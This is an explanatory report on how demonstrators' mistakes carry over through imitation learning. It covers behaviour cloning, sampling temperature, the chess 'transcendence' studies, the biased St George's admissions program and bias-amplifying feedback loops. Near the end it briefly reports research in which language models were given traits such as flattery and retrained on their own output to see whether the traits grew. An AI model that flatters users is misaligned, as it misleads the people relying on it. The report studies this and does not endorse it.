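# How demonstrator mistakes propagate through imitation learning and who should answer for them

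## How machines learn from demonstrations and what counts as a mistake

Imitation learning means training a machine to act by giving it examples of someone else acting. Engineers use it for robot arms, driving software and language models, and many of the examples come from people, who make mistakes. In an early case of copied behaviour doing harm, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to screen applicants as the school's own selectors did. The selectors' choices put women and people with non-European names at a disadvantage, and so did the program's scores. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin, according to *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. This report covers what happens to people's mistakes when a machine copies their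 behaviour, and who should answer for the harm that follows.

The St George's program was fitted by hand, not by machine learning in today's sense. Its author studied how the selectors chose, then adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. Modern imitation learning automates that fitting and can use far more examples, but the aim is still output that matches what somebody did.

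### Two ways to copy

A demonstration is a recorded example of situations and the actions someone took in them. The technical literature calls the demonstrator "the expert", even when the demonstrator lacks expertise. The expert need not be human. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey of machine learning in control engineering, gives the example of engineers using a sophisticated controller that is slow to compute each action to train a faster copy. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns to each situation either an action or a probability for each possible action. The survey names two major families of methods, behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning.

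Behaviour cloning treats the task as prediction. The training data $D$ are pairs of a situation $s$ and the action $a$ that the demonstrator took in it, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{(s,a)\in D} -\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action. The negative logarithm turns it into a penalty of about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9, 0.7 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01. A policy therefore gets a low penalty by giving high probability to whatever the demonstrator did.

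Suppose the records contain the same situation 100 times, a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, and that drivers braked 90 times and failed to brake 10 times. If the policy brakes with probability $q$, the sum is $-90\log q - 10\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.9$. The best possible copy, by this measure, fails to brake one time in ten. The formula has no term for whether braking was right, so behaviour cloning relies on the assumption, stated in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), that the expert acts optimally. The formula also leaves out the results of the actions. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, note that finishing a physical task depends on what the actions do to the world, so producing a plausible sequence of actions is not enough. For example, a gripper can close at the right moment and still miss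 the cup.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the purpose behind the demonstrator's actions. It looks for a reward function (a numerical score for what happens) that would explain the behaviour, then finds a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible. From the braking records it might infer a heavy penalty for hitting pedestrians, and a policy trained on that penalty could brake every time. However, behaviour seldom determines the purpose. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same behaviour the best one. A driver who slows down outside a school may be protecting the children or avoiding a speed camera, and these aims would lead to different driving on a street with children and no camera.

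### Sampling temperature

A policy that gives probabilities leaves something open, namely which action the machine takes on a given occasion. It can draw an action at random in proportion to the probabilities, or always take the most probable one, or do something in between. The setting that governs this is the sampling temperature, $T$. If the model computes a raw score $z_i$ for each option $i$, the probability of choosing that option is

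$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, illustrates the formula with four options scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top option gets 64% of the probability at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, while a temperature near zero gives the top option almost all of the probability (*Reliability Under Randomness*, 2026).

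Temperature is applied after training and doesn't change what the model has learned, but it can change how often a copied mistake appears. In the pedestrian example, the policy that fails to brake 10% of the time at a temperature of 1 fails about 1.2% of the time at 0.5 and almost never near zero. If 60% of the recorded drivers had failed to brake, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the failure rate to about 69%, and near zero the machine would almost never brake. In *Transcendence*, a study of chess-playing models, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the demonstrators, which helps when the majority is right.

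### Four departures from the right action

Errors can arise at two points between a person's intention and a machine's behaviour, first when the person demonstrates the task and again when the machine learns from the recording. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) distinguish the two with the example of a person teaching a robot arm to play air hockey. The person has an ideal way of playing in mind but plays differently, hitting the wrong joystick button or missing the puck. The robot then learns its own policy from the recording. Sagheb and Losey write the demonstrated action as $a = a^* + \epsilon$, where $a^*$ is the action the person meant to show and $\epsilon$ is the error. Behaviour cloning ought to train on $a^*$, but the recording contains only $a$.

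Even $a^*$ is only what the demonstrator meant to do, and that may be wrong. For a machine that learns from records, it helps to separate four ways a demonstrated action can differ from the right one.

A random slip varies unpredictably between occasions and between demonstrators. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, gives the example of a physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. A systematic error recurs whenever the same situation arises. Reason's example is a junior doctor who does not know that patients with kidney disease need an adjusted dose. The doctor will get the dose wrong for each such patient, and so will colleagues with the same gap in their training. When actions are numbers, such as doses or steering angles, random slips over many records of the same situation scatter around the right value and largely cancel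 in the average, while a systematic error shifts the average.

Psychologists use these words somewhat differently. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classifies errors by the person's state of mind. In a slip or lapse, the action did not go as planned, and in a mistake, the person did the wrong thing believing it to be right. Under that scheme, a slip can recur very regularly. Reason describes train drivers who see a red signal as green because they have always met a green one at that spot, and cites British studies in which a small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases where trains passed a red signal. A psychologist would call each misreading a slip, but it would be a systematic error for a machine learning from those drivers, because the records would contain the same fault at the same places, and the pattern in the data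 matters more for copying than the drivers' state of mind.

Some actions look like mistakes only because the record leaves something out. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) mentions hand gestures at intersections, which a human driver can read and a self-driving car may not. A driver who stops at a green light because a police officer has raised a hand is driving well. If the recording shows the light but not the officer, a policy trained on it may sometimes stop at green lights for no reason. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) describe airline staff who set profit margins using knowledge of seasons and events that the dataset omits. They distinguish this from disturbances that the staff cannot see either, such as changes in operating costs that affect the final ticket price.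 The recorded price then differs from the one the staff chose, even though nobody made a mistake.

The last category is rule-breaking that the demonstrator does not regard as a mistake. HSE calls such acts violations and describes them as deliberate but usually well-meaning, often a way to get the job done efficiently. *Driving behaviour in adults with attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder* explains that the Manchester Driving Behaviour Questionnaire, a standard tool in traffic research, classes speeding, tailgating and jumping a red light as violations, and failing to check the mirrors as an error. There is reason to be cautious about this division. Later researchers have often treated it as proof of two separate psychological mechanisms, but *Network models of driver behavior* notes that the study behind it offered them only as a hypothesis. HSE also warns that some failures are hard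 to place in a single category.

Working out why a demonstrator acted as they did is harder for a machine than for a psychologist, because the machine can't interview them. A record of a car doing 38 miles an hour in a 30 zone could come from a driver who briefly misread the speedometer, one who always misjudges speed on that road, one taking a passenger to hospital, or one who thinks the limit is silly. Behaviour cloning treats all four records the same way.

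### By whose standard

Reason observes that there is no agreed definition of error, but that most people take it to involve a deviation from something, such as the person's intention, a good route to a goal or, for some, right conduct. Whether an action is a mistake therefore depends on the standard used. Four matter here: the demonstrator's own aim, the law, the goal of whoever builds the system, and the interest of whoever gets hurt. These often agree, as with the tenfold overdose, which nobody wants. But the driver who keeps up with traffic at 38 is doing what they intend while breaking the law. An engineer who wants the software to blend in with other cars may welcome that example, while a child crossing the road has reason to consider it a mistake.

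These standards conflicted at St George's. The program's author wanted to save the selectors work, and the school also hoped to make staff judgments of candidates more consistent. A 90–95% match with the panel was a success by that goal. But the Commission for Racial Equality found that the result was discrimination under the law, and the rejected applicants lost their interviews however well the program matched the panel. Comparing St George's with other schools would not have revealed the problem, since 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, against 5% at Westminster. Even a method that recovered the selectors' intentions perfectly would have kept marking women down if the selectors had meant to do so.

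### What becomes of a mistake, and in whose hands

Once the standard is fixed, one can measure how often the demonstrators and the learner each make a particular mistake in a given kind of situation. The learner has absorbed the mistake if the two rates are about equal, amplified it if the learner's rate is higher, and filtered it if the learner's rate is lower. The policy that fails to brake 10% of the time, like its drivers, has absorbed their failure. Lowering the temperature filters the failure where most drivers braked and amplifies it where most did not. An error that no demonstrator made has no demonstrator rate to compare with, so it needs a separate explanation.

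These are rates, and total harm also depends on how many decisions the system makes. By 1982 the St George's program was doing all of the school's initial selection. Software that drives no worse than one careless person can cause many more accidents than that person if it runs in every car of a fleet.

The *British Medical Journal* editorial described the program as "merely reflecting" a bias already in the system, which would make St George's a case of absorption. The correlation only partly supports this. It indicates that the program's scores and the selectors' scores rose and fell together across all candidates, but a program could reach 95% while taking somewhat more or fewer points from women than the selectors did. To tell whether the bias was absorbed or amplified, we would need to compare the program's and the selectors' rejection rates for women and minority candidates of equal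 merit. There is some reason to suspect amplification, because one of the hopes for the program was greater consistency, and a consistent program would apply to every such candidate a penalty that some selectors applied only some of the time.

Three parties are involved. The data source produces or supplies the demonstrations, and may be a recorded driver, a paid demonstrator, a data vendor or another model. The designer chooses the data, the training method and the tests, and builds the system. The deployer uses it in a particular setting. A firm that records its own test drivers, trains a policy on the recordings and runs its own taxis is all three. If it instead buys the recordings and licenses the software to a taxi company, the roles are split among three firms, and each may know little about what the others did.

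Control can also shift between the deployer and the designer. The deployer can often set the temperature, and lowering it is a simple way to filter out a rare mistake. But OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, tells its users that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature they send, so with that model the designer controls the setting.

At St George's, the selectors supplied the choices, a colleague wrote the program and the school relied on it, so one institution held every role. Even so, many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias. The Commission for Racial Equality criticised both groups, and held that everyone who takes part in a selection process that uses a program is responsible for finding out what is in it.

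## When copying averages out random slips

A policy that copies people perfectly makes mistakes as often as they do, like the one that failed to brake one time in ten because its drivers did. Random slips are still the easiest mistakes to remove, because they rarely take the same form twice.

Suppose a demonstrator meets the same situation many times and has five possible actions, only one of them right. In 20% of cases the demonstrator's attention lapses and they pick one of the five at random. Otherwise they choose correctly. Some random picks are right, so the right action has probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, and each wrong one has 0.04. With enough records, behaviour cloning recovers these five probabilities. A policy that samples from them at a temperature of 1 errs 16% of the time, as often as the demonstrator. At a temperature of 0.5 it errs about 0.9% of the time, and if it always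 takes the most probable action it never errs.

The machine doesn't need to be told which action is right, because the four wrong actions divide the slips between them and none comes close to 0.84. Even a demonstrator who picks at random 90% of the time chooses the right action with probability 0.28 and each wrong one with 0.18, so the right action is still the most probable. However, the machine would need many more records to tell 0.28 from 0.18 reliably, and at a temperature of 0.1 it would still err about 5% of the time.

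### The chess study

In their study of chess-playing models, Zhang and colleagues turned this argument into a set of theorems. They assume that $k$ experts produced the data and that each was equally likely to supply the action in any situation. A learner with unlimited data then ends up with the average of the experts' policies:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i(a \mid s)$$

According to their Proposition 1, a machine that samples from this mixture at a temperature of 1 can never beat the best expert. The proof is short. Write $R(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy earns. Since the mixture is an average of the experts' probabilities, its reward is the average of their rewards, and an average can't exceed its largest member:

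$$R(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(\pi_i) \le \max_i R(\pi_i)$$

If three demonstrators err 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, a copy of them errs 20% of the time, which is better than the worst demonstrator but worse than the best.

Low temperatures change this. Proposition 3 generalizes the five-action example. If a single expert acts at random with any probability below 1 and correctly otherwise, the copy outperforms the expert at any sufficiently low temperature. Proposition 4 concerns experts with different strengths. If two experts each know the right action in a different half of all situations and pick at random among five actions in the other half, each errs 40% of the time. But in every situation the mixture gives the right action a probability of 0.6 and each wrong one 0.1, so a machine that takes the most probable action is always right.

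To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models on human games from Lichess, an online chess server. They started with about a billion games from January to October 2023 and kept only those by players rated below a ceiling of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time, without being given ratings, rules or a picture of the board.

To measure the models' strength, the researchers first had Stockfish, a strong chess program, play several hundred games on Lichess at three of its difficulty levels, which gave those levels ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140. Each model then played 100 games against each level. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The extra attempts help little near zero temperature, because all five are usually the same move.

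At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither model surpassed the players it was trained on, as Proposition 1 predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its players at any temperature.

Zhang and colleagues also used Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning to find where the improvement came from. In games played by the model with the 1000 ceiling, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was concentrated in a minority of positions, in some of which it exceeded 5 points. This fits the way weak players lose, by playing reasonably for most of a game and then blundering at a critical moment. If different players blunder differently, the sound move is still the most common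 choice, and the model plays it at low temperature.

The vote still did not produce expert chess. At the lowest temperature, the model chose Stockfish's top move about 30% of the time, up from 23%. Many of its other moves were probably adequate, but some must have been poor moves that players at this level commonly make, and voting does not remove those.

Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues give similar evidence from an earlier project in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. They trained nine models, each to predict the moves of Lichess players at one level between 1100 and 1900, and every model plays above the level it was trained on. They compare playing the 1100 model to facing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual oddities tend to cancel out. They say that the model makes the "average move", which must mean the most common move, since chess moves can't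 be averaged. But when a person makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time, so a good share of human blunders are not random.

### Why the 1500 model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of their third model to a lack of diversity among the experts, and in particular among their mistakes. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who slips often, so removing the slips gives 1500-level play. But a player rated 1500 may not resemble a player rated 2000 who slips, because the stronger player knows things that players rated 1500 don't, and voting among them can't supply that knowledge.

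They checked this with normalised entropy, which measures how widely the players' choices spread in a given position. It is 0 if everybody plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. The five-action demonstrator scores 0.41 on this measure. Average entropy was highest in the games of players rated up to 1000 and lowest in those of players rated up to 1500, as the theory would suggest.

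This is rather weak support. The comparison has only three data points, and it covers only positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. Entropy also can't distinguish good variety from bad, since a choice between two equally sound openings raises it just as a choice between a good move and a blunder would. A simulation in the same study provides better evidence. Five artificial experts sorted data into ten classes, each using a distorted version of the correct rule. The researchers controlled the distortions, and the copy beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

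### The condition for averaging to work

The right action must be the most common one in a given situation, but it need not be the majority choice. If 20% of demonstrators choose correctly and the other 80% are spread thinly across many wrong actions, the right action is still the most common.

Scattering depends on uncorrelated errors, meaning that one demonstrator's mistake in a situation doesn't help us predict another's. When people share a misconception or a bad habit, their errors concentrate on one wrong action, which can then get more votes than the right one. Even uncorrelated errors can't scatter when there is only one way to be wrong. If a driver must either brake or not brake, for example, the vote is wrong whenever most drivers are. Filtering by vote therefore works best where there are many ways to go wrong and people choose among them haphazardly.

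Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the scattered case with a network of facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts and held a random false belief in place of each fact they didn't know. A language model trained on text from 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. The researchers made the experts' errors uncorrelated by design, and they warn that uncorrelated errors are rare in practice because people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions about it.

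A real model also has to learn the probabilities, which the theorems assume it has done. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a randomly corrupted one. Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of every wrong solution the corrupting program could have written, about 12 per problem. A model that copied the data exactly would give the correct solution half of the combined probability. The largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), gave it 59%, so it had shifted some probability away from random errors even without a lowered temperature. The smaller models showed no such preference. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent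 false rule, the correct ones gained essentially no probability at any model size.

Krestnikov also had the models solve test problems by always choosing the most probable next character. Under the theorems' assumptions, a model trained on random errors should get nearly all of them right, because the correct solution has half the probability and the rest is split among wrong ones. The 86-million-parameter model solved 53%, and none of these models solved a multi-step arithmetic problem. Choosing the most probable character removes the demonstrators' slips only to the extent that the model has learned what the demonstrators were doing, and small models make many errors of their own.

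The theorems also cover only single decisions. In a task with many successive actions, even a rare error can lead the machine into situations that no demonstrator recorded, where it has no demonstrations to average.

### Selection and generalisation

Abreu and colleagues call the removal of scattered errors "skill denoising", one of three ways in their taxonomy that a copy can outperform everyone it learned from.

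In skill selection, the copy benefits because people tend to demonstrate what they are good at. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 50% in the other's, and that each writes 90% of the text in their own field. With questions split evenly between the fields, each scores 70% overall. A plain copy of their combined text scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%, without any lowering of the temperature. This does not contradict Proposition 1, which assumes that every expert is equally likely to supply every answer. Abreu and colleagues prove a necessary condition for two experts $a$ and $b$:

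$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x)-g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_a(x)$ is the reward that expert $a$ earns on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that $a$ supplied the text about it. On average, then, experts who do better on a question must also write more about it. In the paper's experiments, a model trained on enough such specialists reached almost perfect accuracy even when each specialist knew only 1% of the facts. Selection can therefore correct misconceptions that most people share, as long as those people mostly don't write about the subject, which is a demanding condition for internet text.

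Skill generalisation means combining what different people know into an answer that none of them could give. One expert may know where a person was born and another may know that town's mayor, but neither can name the mayor of the person's birthplace. Combining such facts proved much harder. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of these questions correctly, against 20% for a simple guessing rule, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. Skill generalisation fills gaps in the demonstrators' knowledge and has little to do with their slips.

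### When averaging causes the error

Long before the chess study, engineers noticed that copies could be cleaner than the originals. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe experiments in which three people each flew 30 flights in a simulator and a program turned each person's records into a set of control rules. The program discarded rules that accounted for few examples, which removed many of the pilots' inattentive corrections. The resulting autopilot flew very smoothly, which Bain and Sammut call a "clean-up effect". Some of the smoothness may have come from their software, which also averaged successive control settings before applying them. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, reports that in every area researchers had tried, from balancing poles to operating cranes, copies had occasionally surpassed their originals, but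 that the methods did not guarantee a successful copy.

Bain and Sammut's program sorted control movements into a few ranges, such as a gentle or a sharp pull on the stick, and predicted a range. Many later systems predict a number instead, usually by minimising squared error, the square of the gap between the predicted action and the recorded one. The mean of the recorded actions minimises this error. It works very well when the records scatter around one right value, as when a driver's hands tremble on the wheel, but it can be badly wrong when there are two right values, because it falls between them.

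Imagine an obstacle in the middle of a road. Half the drivers pass it one metre to the left and half one metre to the right. Let $a$ be the car's position in metres, with the obstacle at zero and left negative. The average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 = a^2 + 1$$

which is smallest at $a = 0$, so the policy steers straight into the obstacle. A clear majority does not solve the problem. If 70% of drivers go left, the policy aims 0.4 metres to the left of the obstacle's centre, which may still be a collision, whereas a vote between "left" and "right" would have settled the matter. Lowering the temperature can't help, because the policy has only one number to offer. Every driver in the records drove safely, and the crash results from the designer's choice of what to minimise.

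Robots do fail this way. For *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of pushing a block around an obstacle, half to the left and half to the right. Behaviour cloning with squared error learned to push the block straight into the obstacle. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues had a surgical robot grasp tissue in a task with two valid approaches. The policy trained to predict a single action averaged them and never succeeded. Another policy learned only one of the two approaches and succeeded 85% of the time. A policy therefore doesn't have to reproduce all the variety in its demonstrations, as long as it consistently follows one valid approach.

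Designers can avoid the problem with policies that represent several separate clusters of actions and draw from one of them. But in simulated navigation tasks with 16 valid routes, such policies succeeded only 37% to 52% of the time, even though they covered nearly all the routes. Datres and colleagues trace many of the failures to how the policies transform random noise into actions. If the transformation is smooth, some noise values between those that produce two good routes will produce a path between the routes, and that path may run through an obstacle.

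It is less clear how often this matters outside tasks built to show it. Datres and colleagues estimated that the demonstrations in five standard sets of simulated robot tasks contained averages of 1.0 to about 1.2 distinct options. On those tasks, policies that predict a single action remained competitive with more elaborate ones.

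## When copying keeps or strengthens systematic errors

A policy that always takes the demonstrators' most common action removes scattered mistakes but makes shared ones more frequent. If 60% of demonstrators make the same wrong choice in some situation, the policy makes it every time. It also repeats an error shared by only 35% if 30% choose correctly and the rest make various other errors. Shared habits such as rolling through stop signs are therefore a much bigger problem for imitation than occasional inattention.

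A larger dataset of the same kind does not help. Suppose 60% of people choose the wrong one of two actions, and the machine copies whichever action is more common in its records. With a single record, it has a 60% chance of learning the wrong action. The chance rises to about 85% with 25 records and about 98% with 101. A small sample sometimes contains a correct majority by luck, but this becomes less likely as the sample grows.

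The same happens with numbers. Let each recorded dose be $d + b + \epsilon_i$, where $d$ is the right dose, $b$ is an error that all the doctors share and $\epsilon_i$ is an independent random slip with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ records has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More records reduce only the error from random slips. If doctors prescribe 2 milligrams too much on average and their slips have a standard deviation of 3 milligrams, the typical error is 3.6 milligrams with one record and 2.2 with nine, and it never falls below 2. To get below 2 milligrams, the designer needs records from doctors who don't share the error, or other information, such as patient outcomes.

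### St George's

The assessors at St George's Hospital Medical School shared a bias of this kind. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an assessor himself, began writing a program to screen applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on their written applications, and about 70% of those who reached an interview got an offer, so the first screening largely decided who got in. In 1979 the school had both the program and the assessors grade that year's applicants. The 90–95% match between the two sets of grades persuaded administrators that the program could replace the assessors.

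The application form did not record race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Higher scores were worse. A non-European name added 15 points to an applicant's score, and being a woman added three on average. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect by chance in November 1986 when he passed an office where an administrator, William Evans, was processing applications. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls asking Evans to enter one applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37, a difference equal to the two penalties combined. Evans said that the first version would get an interview and the second would not.

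Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote the next day to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's law against race discrimination. Accounts of the Commission's findings differ on who was harmed. *A Blot on the Profession* estimates that up to 60 applicants a year were harmed because of their sex or race, while *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports up to 60 non-Caucasian applicants in one year. The program ran for about four years, so the total could be as high as 240 if every year was as bad.

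The school's intake hid the problem, because the school could have a fairly diverse student body even while its program turned minority applicants away. Younge explains that many non-Caucasian candidates got the necessary exam grades and then entered through clearing, which fills places still empty after the results come out. Some 37% of non-Caucasian entrants came in that way, against 11% of Caucasians.

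The Commission found that the school itself had directly discriminated, but chose not to serve a formal notice ordering it to stop. The school scrapped the program, tried to contact people it might have wronged, and offered places to three of them. It said it had not known about the racial element, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before its adoption and saw nothing wrong, and that when Evans raised concerns in 1984, a manager told him to keep them confidential. IEEE Spectrum reports that Franglen assured an internal review that the rules came from past admissions data and would have only marginal effects. The rules did come from that data, but 15 points was not marginal for an applicant near the cut-off.

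It is harder to say whether the program was worse than the selectors. The 90–95% match doesn't settle this, and greater consistency could have made outcomes better or worse for applicants with foreign names. Suppose half the selectors took 30 points off for a foreign name and half took none off, while the program always took 15 off. An applicant with such a name and 10 points to spare would have gone from an even chance of rejection to certain rejection, but one with 20 points to spare would have become safe. When Collier confronted him, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse", which could refer to the selectors or to an earlier version of the program.

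Selectors elsewhere discriminated without such a program. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to the United Kingdom's 28 medical schools in 1990, after St George's had dropped its program. Allowing for qualifications and some other predictors, applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, and having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. The program did make the bias much easier to prove, because Collier could change two entries and see how the score changed, which is hard to do with a panel of people. On this evidence, the program kept the selectors' bias, but nobody has shown that it made the bias worse.

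### Measuring amplification

Researchers can more easily tell whether copying keeps or strengthens a systematic error when they have both the training labels and the model's output. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) used two collections of photographs, one labelled with 212 activities and the people doing them, the other with 66 kinds of object that appear alongside people. For each activity or object, they compared the share of men in the training labels with the share in the model's predictions for new photographs. Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training data but 16% in the predictions.

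On average, imbalances grew by 5 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects. Where one sex made up over 70% of the training examples, they grew by 7.2 and 8.1 points, respectively. However, the imbalance grew in fewer than half of the activities.

Training a model for accuracy can lead it to exaggerate an imbalance in its data. If photographs give no clue to the cook's sex and 67% of cooks in the data are women, always answering "woman" is right 67% of the time. Answering "woman" for a random 67% of the photographs is right only $0.67^2 + 0.33^2$, or 56%, of the time. A model that could recognise the person's sex in half of the cooking photographs and answered "woman" for the rest would label 16.5% of cooks as men. This is close to the figure that Zhao and colleagues found, although they did not test this explanation.

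They showed that a designer can limit amplification by adjusting the predictions to keep the proportions close to those in the training data. This reduced amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. The adjustment aims only to restore the original imbalance, so it would not have helped the applicants at St George's.

More recent work suggests that the amount of amplification depends on the model and its settings as well as on the data. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, prove that, under certain assumptions, models trained in the standard way tend to learn the majority's traits and need a minimum amount of further training to get beyond them. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), a small image generator trained on faces, 58% of them women's, roughly reproduced that proportion, while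 deeper versions exaggerated it. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, changed only the settings used to draw images from already trained generators, and found that some settings increased the bias and others reduced it.

### From biased judgements to biased people

The people who labelled the cooking photographs mostly labelled them correctly, but the model turned an imbalance in the pictures into wrong answers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested what happens when the human judgements are slightly wrong. They showed 50 people 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

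The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on the resulting 5,000 judgements and tested it on 300 new arrays. It answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The participants had gradually corrected themselves, giving that answer 57% of the time in the first block of trials and 52% in the later ones, but the network learned from all their judgements.

To find out why the bias grew, Glickman and Sharot replaced the human judgements with artificial labels, 53% of which were "more sad". The network's bias stayed at 3 points when the labels were otherwise accurate, but it answered "more sad" every time when they were otherwise random. Random labels give a network nothing to learn from the faces, so its best strategy is to give the more common answer. A small systematic error is therefore most dangerous when it comes with many random slips, because averaging removes the slips and leaves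 the shared error as the only pattern to copy.

In the last stage, 50 new people judged arrays, saw the network's answer after each one and could then change their own. Before meeting the network, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. During the experiment, the share of "more sad" answers they gave before seeing the network's rose to 56.3% on average and 61.4% in the final block. The bias did not grow in a parallel chain with people in place of the network. People who studied the original judgements answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the people who had made those judgements, and the people who then saw their answers did not become more biased.

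Part of the difference came from whom or what participants believed they were disagreeing with. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network but in only 11% of those with a person. The final figure was 55.3% when the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, and 54.6% when they presented human answers as an AI's.

Half-second judgements of faces are very different from decisions in hiring or medicine, and Glickman and Sharot do not know how long the effect lasts. But they found a similar shift with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator that produced white men 85% of the time when prompted for a financial manager. In an experiment with 100 participants, people who saw these images then picked a white man as the probable financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

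*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes hiring experiments from 2025 in which participants who worked with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They resisted only when the bias was extreme. A reviewer who is supposed to catch a system's bias may therefore adopt it instead.

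### When loops settle and when they grow

A feedback loop forms when people's altered judgements, or the system's own outputs, become training data for the next system. This can happen without any copying of text or images. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of predictive policing. If the software sends patrols to places with many recorded crimes, officers will record more crimes there, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction.

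Some arithmetic shows when such a loop would grow. Let $p_t$ be the share of demonstrations in round $t$ that contain a certain mistake, where there are only two options. If a policy learns this share exactly, samples at temperature $T$ and supplies all the demonstrations for the next round, then

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \left(\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\right)^{1/T}$$

At a sampling temperature of 1, a mistake's share of the outputs stays the same from one round of copying to the next. At 0.5, over four rounds, a mistake that starts at 60% rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and then above 99%, while one that starts at 40% almost disappears.

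Fresh human data limits the growth of the error. If half of each round's demonstrations come from people who still make the mistake 60% of the time, the loop at a temperature of 0.5 stabilizes with the mistake in 75% of the training data and 90% of the policy's own actions, well above the people's own rate. Fresh data helps less if the people have been learning from the system, as in the faces experiment.

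Experiments with language models have found both outcomes. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and then repeatedly trained a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's output. The traits mostly persisted or faded. Of 270 runs with generated documents, only 12 showed an increase of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Increases tended to occur with training sets of only about 30 examples. With larger sets, one trait stayed level for 20 rounds. These results fit the arithmetic for a temperature of 1, where the share should stay constant apart from chance variation, which is largest in small samples.

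Traits did grow reliably under a different procedure. In each round, Roe and colleagues trained a model to prefer the latest version's responses to the original's, then continued from the trained model in the next round. Every round pushed in the same direction, and some runs reached an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly vanished. A company that keeps updating one model on the preferences of users who like the model's current habits would be closer to the procedure without restarts.

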